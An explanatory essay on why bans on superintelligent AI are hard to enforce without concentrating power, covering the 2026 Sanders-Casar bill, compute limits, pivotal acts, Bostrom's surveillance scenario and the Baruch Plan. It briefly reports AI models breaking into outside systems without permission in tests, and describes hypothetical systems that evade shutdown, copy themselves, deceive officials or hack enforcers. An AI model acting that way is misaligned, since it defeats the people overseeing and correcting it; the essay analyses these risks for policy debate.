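# Why a ban on powerful AI is hard to enforce without concentrating power

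## What the proposed bans would forbid

Today's proposed bans are aimed at artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially better than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody is known to have built ASI, but several AI companies are openly trying to. A growing number of scientists, campaigners and politicians want governments to prohibit it. They disagree about exactly what to forbid, and most have said little about who would enforce the ban.

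Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes an early and detailed version of such a ban. Its narrator visits a country without modern machinery, where a professor had argued that machines were evolving far faster than people and would eventually become their masters. The Erewhonians fought a civil war over the question, which halved the population, and then destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years. They settled on that cutoff after haggling, partly over whether washerwomen could keep a certain kind of mangle. They also outlawed all further invention, and the winning side treated its opponents so harshly that no opposition survived. Butler was mostly joking, but his ban already required someone to decide which machines to forbid, and it left nobody able to check the winners' power.

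Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) is set thousands of years after the Butlerian Jihad, a crusade against computers and thinking machines. Many readers take the name as a nod to Butler. The crusade left behind a commandment: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." One character explains that the danger came from the people who owned the machines. Others had handed their thinking to machines in the hope of becoming free, she says, but "that only permitted other men with machines to enslave them." Society is still unequal under the ban, with power held by a guild that has a monopoly on space travel, a secretive sisterhood and a hereditary aristocracy.

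The current debate includes fears of both the machines and their owners. Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of the American bill described below, warned of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI".

### Superintelligence, compute and chips

ASI is a step beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks. Both terms are loosely defined. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company's new model Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), but there is no agreed test for whether he was right. Testing for ASI would be harder, because the examiners might have to grade work that none of them could have done.

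Compute is easier to define. A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers over and over until the model's output improves. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, or arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point). More compute has tended to produce a more capable model, which is why lawmakers use it when they need a number to put in a statute. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

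Almost all of this arithmetic runs on specialized processors, or AI chips, which do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's H100 is the usual yardstick, and analysts often measure chip stockpiles in *H100-equivalents*. One H100 can do close to 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If a training run gets 40 percent of that, a reasonable working assumption, 10,000 H100s reach 10^25 operations in about a month, and 1,000 reach it in a little under ten months. A mid-sized company might have 1,000 H100s, but no hobbyist does.

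### The proposals

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and controllably, along with strong public support. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, as well as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The short statement didn't specify a technical limit, a penalty or an enforcer, which is partly why people who might have disagreed about those details could all sign it.

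Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argued for an international treaty in an essay of June 2026. He returned to the subject that September in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), urging governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot". A treaty is especially hard to enforce because no government has authority over the countries that sign it.

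The American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is narrower in reach and much more specific. Senator Bernie Sanders announced it on 3 September 2026, and Axios described him as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

The bill's permanent part would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying ASI. *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, from the Hong Kong news site HK01, adds that the bill would also ban owning or funding it. The same prohibitions would cover systems with what the sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". HK01 lists among these the systems' ability to evade a shutdown, carry out unauthorized cyberattacks, improve the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and recursively improve themselves,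 using their own abilities to become more able. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists deceiving humans.

The temporary part is a freeze on AI systems whose training took at least 10^25 operations. The head of a new department would adjust this threshold every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system (fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a task), and companies could not deploy the ones they had not yet released. These terms come from The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The threshold is about half the computation used to train GPT-4, the best model of early 2023.

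The new body would be a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of scientists. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could also order a dangerous system taken off the internet, modified or made inoperative. The sponsors' press release, in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, adds that the department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. This would give a good deal of power to one department, whose head the president would choose.

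Company decision-makers and individuals acting on their own could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations, a penalty the sponsors compare with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other employees could be banned from the industry for ten years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that permanently dissolves a firm and cancels its charter. The government could also seize assets and intellectual property connected with a violation.

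A domestic law binds only people under U.S. jurisdiction. The bill would therefore instruct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, and the sponsors want to use export controls to keep other countries from building ASI. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause before an international agreement exists.

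Neither version has left committee. Republicans controlled Congress when the sponsors introduced the bill, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) noted that its chances were poor. But several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should play such games. Democrats then won both chambers in the elections of 3 November. The next day, Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original House sponsors, called for the party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

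The bill looks quite likely to remain a live issue in 2027, and a hearing or floor vote that year looks quite possible, but it looks much less likely to become law. Bills lapse at the end of a Congress, so unless this one passes in the closing weeks, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it after the new Congress meets in January 2027. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but declined to endorse the ban and asked for something "more measured". Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. He told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". His administration has ruled out mandatory licenses for new models and favors voluntary commitments, such as the White House accord that several AI companies signed that month.

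### Outcomes, inputs and activities

The bill mixes different kinds of prohibition, which have to be enforced in very different ways. A legislature can forbid an *outcome* (superintelligence itself), an *input* (compute, chips or data centers) or an *activity* (certain kinds of research).

Forbidding the outcome comes closest to what the campaigners want, but it leaves the enforcer the most to decide. Small differences in wording can change what a ban covers, as the sponsors' own definitions show. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from before the bill's introduction, defined ASI as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That sounds more like AGI, and read literally, it might have covered Astra, if Brockman was right about the model, which his company released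 the day Sanders announced the bill. By 23 September the definition had become AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", which is narrower, though still broader than ASI in the strict sense of nearly all tasks.

Even the later wording doesn't specify which humans to compare with (the average person or the best specialist), how to count domains, or who does the counting. The definition also covers any system capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. A system could meet that description while being mediocre at most things, and no one could responsibly test for it directly. Officials would have to infer this capability from smaller experiments, and do so before the system is finished, because a later finding that it is superintelligent may come too late. They would therefore enforce an outcome ban based on forecasts, and a company's existence could depend on whether they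 believe a particular forecast.

A limit on inputs leaves officials much less discretion, because an engineer with the right records can work out whether a training run used 10^25 operations. But the number is only a proxy for danger. It covers a large model that only answers customers' complaints, and it can miss a dangerous small one if researchers find a way to get more capability out of less compute, as they regularly do. Legislators also disagree on the number. An earlier Senate bill on testing advanced AI, in the text published by the U.S. Congress in 2025, set its threshold above 10^26 operations, ten times higher.

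Adjusting the threshold every year is a sensible way to keep it up to date, but it gives whoever resets it discretion over which companies may go on working. That power is still more visible than case-by-case judgment, because everyone can read the new number and a court can ask for the reasons behind it. A rule based on something cruder, such as construction, would avoid even that discretion. In March 2026 the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders published a separate bill to halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers, and there is little room to dispute whether a data center is being built or upgraded. But the bill would stop harmless projects along with dangerous ones, and it would not keep anyone from training a model on chips that are already installed.

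A legislature might also forbid some research, such as work on making training more efficient or on systems that design their successors. A compute limit becomes less effective as methods improve, so a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, restricts some research as well as compute. But research happens in people's heads, in conversation and on ordinary computers. To find out whether a mathematician is working on a forbidden problem or a closely related permitted one, an official would have to look at notes and messages and judge the mathematician's purpose. Of the three kinds of ban, this one intrudes most on people who have done nothing dangerous.

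The precursor clause falls between these types and would probably give the new department its greatest practical power. Officials can test for an ability to evade shutdown or break into computers before anything superintelligent exists, but present systems may already qualify. MeriTalk reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all got into outside organizations' systems without permission during tests that went wrong in 2026. Yet Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI, and he speaks warmly of medical breakthroughs. To apply the clause without pausing all AI, the department would have to decide how much deception or hacking ability is too much.

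### Banning what does not yet exist

A natural objection is that the proposed bans are premature because nobody can describe a superintelligence in detail. On this view, any law written against one would either fail to cover it or prohibit something else.

A law can ban something that does not yet exist. Britain banned human reproductive cloning in 2001, and many other countries have done the same, although there is still no confirmed case of a cloned human being. The case for acting early is stronger with ASI, since the people who want a ban think the first instance might be impossible to undo. A ban also doesn't need to describe the finished system, because it can cover compute, chips and dangerous precursor abilities, which already exist and which officials can measure, if imperfectly.

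The comparison with cloning is imperfect. Legislators in 2001 knew which laboratory procedure they were forbidding, but nobody knows which training run or new idea would produce a superintelligence, or whether it would show any of the signs on the sponsors' list. The objection doesn't prove that a ban is impossible, but it does mean that somebody must guess how far short of superintelligence to draw the line. They must also move the line as the technology changes, and act against people who may sincerely believe they are on the right side of it.

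A ban works only if somebody can find violators and stop them in time. A common objection, the enforcement problem, is that this enforcer must be stronger than any violator and may even need the forbidden technology to stay ahead. If so, a ban meant to prevent anyone from gaining overwhelming power would give that power to its enforcer.

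## The argument that a ban needs an enforcer stronger than any violator

The enforcement problem is easier to judge as a series of steps:

1. Some people, companies or governments will want to break the ban.
2. One success may be enough to defeat it.
3. The enforcer must therefore find and stop every violator.
4. This takes a lasting edge over all of them.
5. Whoever has such an edge can use it for other purposes.

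Several of the people who developed this argument thought a very strong enforcer might be worth having. Opponents of a long ban only later used similar reasoning to argue that the drawbacks would be too great.

### A machine as the enforcer

The inventor Ray Kurzweil had suggested "fine-grained relinquishment", which meant giving up selected dangerous technologies and developing the rest. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Ben Goertzel (2011), an AI researcher who was trying to build AGI himself, doubted that anybody could enforce this. He thought that regulators were too slow and that technical progress kept reducing the money, education and intelligence people needed to cause great destruction. He thought a broader halt was no better, because he expected China and Russia to treat it as an opportunity if the United States stopped developing AI.

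His alternative was an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman AGI that would protect people from their own inventions while they worked out how to create something much more powerful safely. "Mildly" is relative, since he suggested that the Nanny might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems around the world and control over a huge number of robots, as well as factories, buildings and self-driving cars. Its designers would give it a set of fixed goals:

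- prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to do its job;
- help to end disease, involuntary death and material scarcity;
- avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance;
- avoid changing its own goals, or changing its own intelligence quickly;
- listen to thoughtful people who believe it has misunderstood its goals;
- hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

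Goertzel based his AI Nanny proposal on five premises. He held that there is no practical way to halt the exponential advance of technology, that small groups will be able to do more and more damage with fewer resources, and that humans will become less and less able to monitor these developments and prevent disasters. He also thought an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could reliably produce a good Singularity, the upheaval he expected to follow from vastly superhuman intelligence. His last premise was the value judgment that a permanent or very long limit on new technology would be undesirable.

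Goertzel claims that nobody can halt technology, but the Nanny's duties would include halting some of it. Both views can hold only if the Nanny could do what governments can't, and nobody could confirm that before giving it control. The Nanny would also count as a superintelligence under the usual definition, so it could enforce a ban on superintelligence only if the ban exempted it.

He answered the complaint that his plan would require a world government with "OK, yes it would … sort of." Either one party would install the Nanny without everyone else's permission, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate much more closely than they did in 2011. He argued that the builders would have good reason not to secretly program it to obey only them, because rivals who suspected an override might capture and torture them for the password. He thought that an open, international and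 democratic project would reduce the danger. But he answered only "Oops" when he imagined someone noticing a fatal flaw shortly after the launch.

Goertzel called the idea odious and irritating, but he couldn't think of a realistic alternative that was less odious. His later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also allowed for a Nanny that would hold off the Singularity forever, in which case the handover would never happen.

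### Watching everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), reached a similar conclusion without relying on a superhuman machine. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A government might ban nuclear physics, but the secret would leak or someone abroad would rediscover it. Even if the government then confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people for possession, many cities would probably still burn. In reality, a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce.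 He thinks humanity was lucky in this respect.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably watch and intercept everyone inside their borders, the world has no reliable way to solve its most serious coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

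Bostrom concludes that a general solution would require two new capacities: extremely effective preventive policing to stop individuals and small groups, and strong global governance to restrain states. Some dangers would need both. For example, if a single person could start a pandemic that killed billions, even one country that refused to monitor its citizens would put everyone else at risk.

As an example of intensive policing, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones send a continuous encrypted recording to computers, which classify the wearer's activity in real time. If the activity looks suspicious, an official watches the feed and can ask for an explanation or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, such a system could cover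 the whole world for less than 1 percent of global GDP. For 8 billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is his assumption about how cheap the equipment might become, not an estimate of its current price.

He does not endorse the Panopticon, and he leaves open both whether the hypothesis is true and whether the protection would be worth the dangers. He acknowledges that better social control could help despots survive rebellions, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might permanently end political progress. But two of his remarks support the argument that a ban needs a dominant enforcer. He suggests that a global institution might keep its own nuclear weapons as a buffer against any state that tried to rebuild an arsenal. He also says that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could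 impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is moving the world toward anything like easy nuclear weapons, and he warned against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom says that restricting materials is a great way to deal with some threats but useless when the ingredients are already everywhere, so much depends on which of his two kinds of bomb AI resembles. Training a leading model still takes thousands of specialized chips, so it is more like enriching uranium than collecting glass. A finished model is closer to glass, because anyone who obtains the file can copy it.

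### The first developer as the enforcer

A third possibility is that the first group to build a powerful AI uses it to stop all the others. People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, call this a pivotal act. *Pivotal act*, an article on the alignment reference site Arbital, defines the term slightly more broadly, as any good event that settles the outcome in humanity's favor or greatly improves the odds.

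In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known argument that a ban needs an enforcer stronger than any violator. He notes that AI chips are everywhere and that researchers keep publishing better methods. Two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, he writes, five others will be able to as well. If every major developer holds back, that only delays the danger, unless hardware and software progress both stop completely worldwide. He concludes that while few groups have AGI, one of them must use it to prevent the rest from building a dangerous version.

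His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips used for most AI training. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it as a slight overestimate of the power needed. He also denies that any weak pivotal act exists. He argues that an AI able to stop every rival project would be capable enough to be dangerous if misaligned, so its builders would have to align it properly on the first serious attempt.

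Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, had criticized this kind of plan two months earlier in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022). He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he rejects the conclusion that the first developer should use its AGI to destroy everybody else's hardware, because he thinks it wrongly assumes that the developer has to do everything itself. He argues that well before it has AGI, a company will probably have surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation.

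Critch also thinks the intention does harm even if no one acts on it. A company with such a plan would need employees who could tolerate its hostility toward the rest of the world. Other institutions would stop cooperating with it, and its own staff would suspect each other of disloyalty. Once the company had a powerful system, it would be under pressure to use it quickly, before rivals could defend themselves. Those rivals would hear about the plan from former employees, fear for their property and physical safety, and race harder. The AGI might also be deceptive, and then its owners would have sent a dangerous machine to break into other people's buildings.

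Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to forcibly disable hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, which do less incidental damage than explosives, but he doesn't want AI companies to be the ones preparing to use them. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he explains that he doesn't object to a large change of course, but does object to getting all of it from one person, institution or AI system when many of them could bring it about together.

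One reader replied to Critch that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and argued that people who favor pivotal acts have made no logical error and are simply more pessimistic about persuading governments. That seems fair, and it makes the dispute partly about whether governments can be persuaded. But a pivotal act doesn't avoid politics either. Another commenter under *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* pointed out that people could manufacture new chips after the old ones burned. Whoever burned them would probably have to become the government, or win over the existing ones, to keep the ban in force. It might be harder to get an AI that could do all this safely than to get governments to agree.

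Yudkowsky later proposed that states enforce a ban. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* (2023), he called on governments to close all the large computing clusters, limit the compute anyone could use for training, and keep lowering the limit as methods improved. Governments would make no exceptions for their own militaries, track every GPU sold, and be willing to destroy a rogue data center, even at the risk of war. The proposal aims for the worldwide stop that *AGI Ruin* treats as the one exception to its argument, and its enforcers would have armies rather than a superior AI.

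### A world government as the enforcer

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, distinguish between local measures, which make one AI safe, and global measures, which deal with every AI anyone might build. They sort the global measures into four groups: governments could prevent advanced AI altogether, the first superintelligent AI could prevent any others, many AIs could police one another, or humans could become part of the AI. The Nanny and the pivotal act both belong to the second group.

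A ban is a form of prevention, but the authors think it would also need a dominant power. They imagine a United Nations agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites, but with much tighter and faster controls. This agency would be "functionally equivalent to a world government designed specifically to contain AI" and would need the authority to use force, possibly including cyberweapons and even nuclear weapons. The authors expect little support for this unless something spectacular happens first, such as a computer virus with machine learning abilities taking over hundreds of airplanes and crashing them into nuclear power plants.

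Such an agency would have one official purpose, but it could still use its nuclear arsenal for others, even if its charter forbade them. Turchin and colleagues mention less drastic options. Laws in the most developed countries might substitute for a global ban, with military coalitions enforcing it in smaller states. A global authority could also restrict a scarce input, such as the output of the roughly 200 chip factories then in operation, although existing computers might be enough to build a dangerous AI.

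The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has made the fullest case that a long ban leads to tyranny. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023) estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. He was unsure whether a brief pause would be good or bad, but he thought an indefinite one would probably do more harm than good.

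Barnett argues that a country that broke the agreement might become richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. Governments have never eliminated tax havens, and the reward for defying an AI ban would be far larger. Forcing unwilling countries to take part might mean war. Enforcement would also get harder as training became cheaper. Barnett expects that developers will eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. Small groups can also find better algorithms and publish them online, and stopping that work would mean policing what people ordinarily regard as free speech. He concludes that a global police state is plausibly the only way to maintain a pause for more than a few decades, though he says he is uncertain. He would accept such a state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he didn't think the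 evidence came close to showing that.

*AI pause will likely backfire*, from the same debate, claims that the global governance needed for a pause would raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny to an unacceptable level. If so, a campaigner who fears that AI will cause an irreversible catastrophe has to weigh that risk against the risk that the enforcer will cause one.

The comparison with tax havens is weaker than it looks. Tax havens survive partly because the harm they do is tolerable and influential people benefit from them, and no government has treated one as a threat to its own existence. Some bans that Barnett himself cites, on human cloning and heritable changes to human genes, have lasted for years without a police state. But cloning a person would not make a country rich, so these bans don't show that a ban on powerful AI could withstand the incentives he describes.

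At the working speed assumed earlier, 100 H100s would take nearly ten months to perform the 10^24 operations in Barnett's estimate, and a single H100 would take about 79 years. A small company could therefore manage the training, but someone with a home computer could not. The estimate is only a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders bill, so if Barnett is right, someone could eventually train human-level AI without reaching the bill's current limit.

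### Who would try, and whether one success is enough

Some people would almost certainly want to break a ban. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on Bostrom's paper, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This objection is much weaker for AI than for bioweapons, where a violator usually intends to kill. An AI developer may instead want money or scientific glory, or may believe that its system is safe. If many groups judge the danger separately, the most optimistic may go ahead even if nearly all the others decide against it.

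Supporters of a treaty reply that the danger gives everyone a reason to comply. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. A guest commentary from RUSI, a British defense think tank, also appeals to this shared interest and proposes that Britain ban superintelligence at home before assembling a coalition of states. This shared danger gives governments a reason to comply if they believe superintelligence would be uncontrollable, but not if they expect to control it. Trump's remark that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" suggests that his government expects to control it.

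A single violation could defeat the ban if it produced an uncontrollable superintelligence, because there might be no chance to recover. But a model trained slightly above a compute limit would probably be no more dangerous than models that already exist. A ban on superintelligence alone leaves no room for violations, whereas one that sets its limit well below the dangerous level can survive some, as long as the enforcer notices them before anyone goes much further.

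An enforcer's chance of success also depends heavily on the number of capable violators. Suppose an enforcer has a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each attempt, and the attempts are independent. If large companies and states make 20 attempts, the chance of stopping all of them is 98 percent. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from mass destruction, which would be at least 8,000 people worldwide. If all 8,000 could make an attempt, the chance of stopping every one would be about 0.03 percent. The main difference between the two cases is how many people can get the equipment.

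### Consent and deterrence

Most laws don't depend on stopping every violator. The police don't watch everyone to prevent murder, and most people wouldn't commit one anyway. The likelihood of arrest deters some of the rest, and the law still works despite the murders that happen. On this view, the enforcement problem comes from holding a ban on AI to a standard that no other law could meet. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, takes a similar approach to countries that reject a ban. Its page *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* calls for strict enforcement, with enough monitoring to make evasion difficult and costly.

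*Pause For Thought*, a review of the 2023 debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, relays an argument that regulation usually prevents the bad things it targets, and that its typical failing is to prevent good things too. As an example, the essay says that the United States has had no major nuclear accident since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in 1975, largely because the commission kept new plants from being built. That overlooks the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, although the accident released little radiation. The history still supports the view that an ordinary regulator can hold back an industry without anything like a police state, but a ban on superintelligence might not survive a failure as serious as Three Mile Island.

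Deterrence is weaker here because a violator who succeeds might become too powerful to punish. Let *p* be the chance that the enforcer catches a violator before the work is finished, *L* what the violator would lose if caught, and *G* what it would gain from success. A violator who cares only about its expected gain will give up if *pL* is at least (1 − *p*)*G*, or equivalently if *p* is at least *G*/(*G* + *L*). The required chance of getting caught is 50 percent if the gain equals the loss, and 90 percent if the gain is nine times the loss.

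Barnett and Miotti disagree mostly about *G*, the violator's gain. If Barnett is right that a defector could become richer than everyone else combined, few penalties would be large enough, and the enforcer would have to catch nearly everyone. If Miotti is right that superintelligence would destroy its builder too, *G* is negative, and the enforcer only has to deter people who don't believe this. Many of them work at companies with offices, investors and hundreds of employees. A realistic prospect of prison and bankruptcy would probably stop most of them, but it would be much less likely to stop a government.

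### Force and AI as separate advantages

In this argument, "stronger" can mean having more coercive power, which comes from money, law and arms, or having a better AI than the violator. An enforcer would have to build what the ban forbids only if it needed the better AI.

Large states can already coerce any company in their territory. A government doesn't need a better model than OpenAI's to cut off power to the company's data centers or arrest its executives. A coalition of large states can also coerce most other countries. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) relies on this power in its treaty proposal, which draws on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An international body would monitor AI development, and responses to violations could include sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure. Scher admits that inspectors might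 struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work, but more weapons wouldn't help them do so.

An enforcer might need an edge in AI under two conditions. One is that the forbidden work fits on ordinary hardware. With no scarce chips to track, the enforcer would have to know what people were doing on hundreds of millions of computers, which makes mass surveillance very likely. Only machines could review that much activity, but they might not need to be superintelligent. The software behind Bostrom's freedom tags only has to flag suspicious behavior for a human official, and he thinks states could deal with much of the danger from small groups by making full use of existing technology. The enforcer would need something closer to the forbidden AI if telling illegal research from legal research took as much insight as doing the research.

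The other condition is that the violator already has a strong system. The system might copy itself to other computers, break into the enforcer's networks, deceive officials or help its owners design weapons. Cutting power to one building would then be too late. Tools like the electromagnetic pulses that Critch wants might still work if someone had prepared them in advance and knew where to aim them. Otherwise the enforcer would have good reason to want an AI at least as capable as the violator's.

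Both conditions are more likely the later a ban begins. If governments act while training still needs thousands of chips and before anyone has a system that can resist a shutdown, they can rely on the coercive power they already have. That advantage may not last, because the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. Preserving it would require continued limits on chips and research, which would probably have to get stricter.

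No country has a coercive edge over a great power with nuclear weapons. Neither the United States nor China could force the other to close a secret AI project without risking nuclear war. Either government might conclude that only a better AI would let it enforce the ban on the other, but a program to build one would look exactly like a violation. Alternatively, both could comply because they want the ban or because each can see that the other is keeping it. Neither would then be stronger than every violator, but the ban would depend on their continued agreement.

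### Using the power for other purposes

*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, also from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares' book, argues that one more prohibition would hardly affect the power of the state. Governments already regulate many things, and they have banned chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian. On this view, restricting one research program is a big deal for the AI industry but "a drop in the bucket" for society as a whole.

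This is convincing when the enforcer uses powers it already has. An inspector who counts chips in a data center learns very little about anyone's private life or political opinions. Officials could still abuse their power by refusing a license to a company whose owner had criticized the president, but a court can examine the refusal, and the harm falls mainly on a few firms.

It is much less convincing for the kind of surveillance Bostrom describes. A network that can detect an illegal experiment in someone's kitchen can also detect a meeting of the political opposition. Bostrom considers building such a system in advance and keeping it on standby, but he concedes that this would bring some of the same risks, because a later government could find it ready to use.

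An edge in AI would be easier to use for other purposes than any other kind of edge. An enforcer with an ASI would also have an advantage in finance, propaganda, espionage and war. If the ban worked, nobody else would have a comparable system to use in resisting the enforcer.

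## What earlier weapons bans show

In 1946 the United States proposed an international enforcer that would possess the technology it kept from everyone else. The proposal failed, and the bans that governments later adopted work differently. These bans are the best evidence on whether an enforcer has to possess what it forbids, although AI differs from all the technologies they cover.

### The Baruch Plan

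At the end of the Second World War only the United States had atomic bombs, and its officials disagreed about how long this would last. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union was much further behind, and compared its industry to an oxcart and America's to an automobile.

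In March 1946 a State Department committee proposed giving up the American monopoly on atomic weapons. Consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had worked out the details in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They assumed that inspectors alone could not stop a government from building bombs, so a new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and do all the dangerous work itself. Countries could still operate civilian power plants. The Authority would spread its own plants among several countries so that none would be far ahead if the arrangement broke down.

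Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented a harsher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), comes close to the modern argument about AI. He said that the Authority "must itself be the world's leader in the field of atomic knowledge", because otherwise it might not recognize misuse. Under his plan, only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. Baruch also thought a monopoly would make inspection easier, because inspectors who found anyone else running a dangerous plant would know it was illegal without having to work out what it was for.

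So Baruch's enforcer needed the forbidden knowledge mainly to detect violations. Baruch wanted penalties to be swift and certain, with no great power able to veto them. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the penalties might have included atomic attack. Baruch estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants could have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, so there would be little time for debate.

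The order of the steps was a serious problem for the Soviet Union. A survey of Soviet uranium would come at the start, but the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its raw materials. He said the United States was asking the Soviets to give up both before it decided whether to continue negotiating.

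The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would first outlaw atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. They would have six months from the start of the agreement to pass their own laws against violations, according to *RUSSIAN VIEWS ON ATOMIC ENERGY*, a press report in the National Library of New Zealand. The Security Council veto would remain. Gromyko later argued that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control, according to *ATOMIC ENERGY CONTROL*, a contemporary report in Papers Past.

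The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, objected that governments had tried bans without inspection before. According to Papers Past's *SOVIET'S PROPOSAL*, he pointed out that thirty countries had signed a 1925 protocol against using gas or bacteria in war, but all the major powers had kept researching these weapons and had large stocks when the next war came. He had a good point about inspection, but it didn't answer the Soviet complaint about who would go first. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to the Soviet side, adds that the United States controlled a majority of votes. Without a veto, Moscow could expect to lose any dispute over whether it had cheated.

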